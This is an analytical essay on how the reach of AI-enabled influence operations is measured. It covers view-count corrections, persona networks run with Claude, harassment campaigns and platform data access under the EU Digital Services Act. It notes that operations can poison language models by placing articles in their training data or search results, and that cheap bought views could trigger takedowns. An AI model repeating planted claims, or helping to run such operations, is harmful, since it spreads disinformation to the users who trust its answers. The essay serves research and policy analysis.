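| OpenAI, February 2026 | Views per post, followers, category | Left in the view counts | Not addressed |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Visible engagement, category | Looked for amplification by authentic accounts | No view total |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Articles placed, an outlet's followers, category | — | — |
| Sadek and Fulde-Hardy | Views, subscribers, visible engagement | Inferred from missing or fake comments | Not addressed |
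| Huet and colleagues | Views on X, posts, false claims | No correction described | Not addressed |
| Bloomberg, as summarised by Meduza | Stories, followers | No view total | No view total |

### The dispute over reach

Researchers have good reason to want corrected figures, because raw view counts exaggerate threats and the people who run influence operations benefit from exaggeration. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), a joint study from Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford, notes that intelligence agencies have historically inflated the impact of their own operations for bureaucratic gain. Russian operators in Latin America used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and took credit for events they had nothing to do with. When a respected organisation publishes a raw view count, such operators can cite it as independent evidence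 of their impact.

Raw view counts are even more dangerous if they trigger official action. CREST (2026), a British centre for research on security threats, suggests a disinformation impact scale that would measure engagement, virality, spread across platforms, amplification by influencers and calls to action. Crossing a threshold could prompt a police response or platform takedowns. If one of the thresholds were 100,000 views on X, anybody could cross it for less than €7 at the price NATO's researchers paid. An operator could trigger the response at will, or buy views for a rival's post to get it removed. A threshold based on corrected reach would be much harder to abuse, though corrected reach takes longer to calculate.

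One argument against relying on exposure figures is that some operations don't need a large audience. In April 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake personas on Facebook and X for several political clients. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts over a long period, but none of their posts went viral. Anthropic concluded that researchers needed new ways to assess operations that work by building relationships and joining communities.

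*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, starts from that case and proposes a framework that covers conversations between individual people and AI systems, how well an operation has integrated itself into a community, and the information that AI models contain. The last matters because people now ask chatbots about the news. If an operation's articles end up in a model's training data or search results, the model may repeat their claims in private conversations, which post view counts don't include. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, who otherwise think the threat is overstated, also list the poisoning of language models as a possible long-term consequence.

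Harassment is another case where reach is a poor guide to an operation's effect. OpenAI's February report describes Chinese "cyber special operations" against dissidents. The operation's videos attacking Japan's prime minister got at most four views each, which makes the whole programme look weak. But its operators also claimed to have spread a fake obituary of one dissident and filed thousands of abusive reports against another, Hui Bo, to get his X account restricted. The account was restricted, though OpenAI could not confirm why. If the operators caused the restriction, the operation's main effect was to reduce the number of people who saw Hui Bo's posts.

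Measuring reach and frequency together would answer part of the objection. In an invented example, a network of personas holds conversations with 500 people, who each see 40 of its messages, while a fabricated clip gets 20,000 views from 15,000 people. Both have 20,000 views, but a reach of 500 with a frequency of 40 describes the personas' work fairly well. The same measures could in principle apply to chatbot answers, with each answer containing the false claim counted as one exposure. But if the 500 people in the example are a party's local organisers, their number is a poor guide to how much the operation matters, and the analyst has to say who they are.

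The two camps disagree less than they seem to. The ICML paper accepts that the Breakout Scale is comprehensive and appropriate for operations that seek virality, which include most of those in the table above. OpenAI acknowledges that the campaigns it reported in June don't seem to have shifted public opinion. In August it wrote that the Russian think tank's infrastructure mattered more than its audience, and that the immediate impact appeared limited. People who want corrected reach figures have to accept that even a perfect figure would not show whether anyone was persuaded or whether a senator was among the viewers.

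The main weakness of the argument against judging operations by reach is that it is hard to disprove, since one can say of any failed operation that it built infrastructure, tested its arguments or might grow later. An assessment that relies on such claims should name evidence that would count against them, such as personas whose replies real users ignore, or a think tank that no journalist has quoted after a year. The ICML framework will need similar tests, because "community integration" could otherwise overstate operators' success as much as raw views do. Even if the objections to reach are right, a report that quotes a view count as a sign of importance should still correct that count.

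### What platforms could release

Platforms already share some data about the operations they remove. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* points out that researchers still see little of the effect on users. Meta's takedown notices have traditionally given the number of accounts that followed an operation's pages, which says little about the people who saw its posts through reshares. A short set of additional figures would settle most of the uncertainty in an outside estimate:

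- **Unique accounts** that saw at least one of the operation's posts, counted once across all of them and split into direct and indirect exposure. In the earlier worked example, this alone reduced the gap between the ends of the range from 16-fold to about 5-fold.
- **Country** of those accounts, which is more useful than the country of the views.
- **Views later removed** as fake, with the date of removal. Journalists could then correct a figure they had quoted from the first day.
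- **Counting rules** in force when the views accrued.

None of these would identify a user, as long as the platform withheld figures for very small groups. The work is feasible, since Facebook produced its estimates of the Internet Research Agency's audience within weeks when the US Senate wanted them, and Meta later calculated direct and indirect audiences for Appel and colleagues. Platforms may still be reluctant, because a figure for removed views also shows how many fake views they displayed.

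In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to obtain some of this data from very large platforms. One covers public data, such as posts and their view counts, and is open to non-profit organisations as well as universities. Platforms have been slow to comply. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

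The other route covers internal records and has had detailed rules since October 29, 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can protect the data. If it approves the project, the regulator sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if releasing it would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken security. The rules give individual users' histories of exposure to content as an example of data researchers might request, and counting unique viewers requires those histories.

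The procedure is too slow for a report that has to come out the week an operation surfaces. It also excludes most of the organisations that write such reports, because companies such as Graphika and NewsGuard are not independent of commercial interests. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, so a study of fake celebrity videos aimed at American voters might not qualify, though one of Storm-1516's campaign against France and Germany almost certainly would. A university team could ask X how many French accounts saw at least one of the 38,000 posts about Macron and Epstein, and how many of the 20.4 million views X has since judged to be fake.
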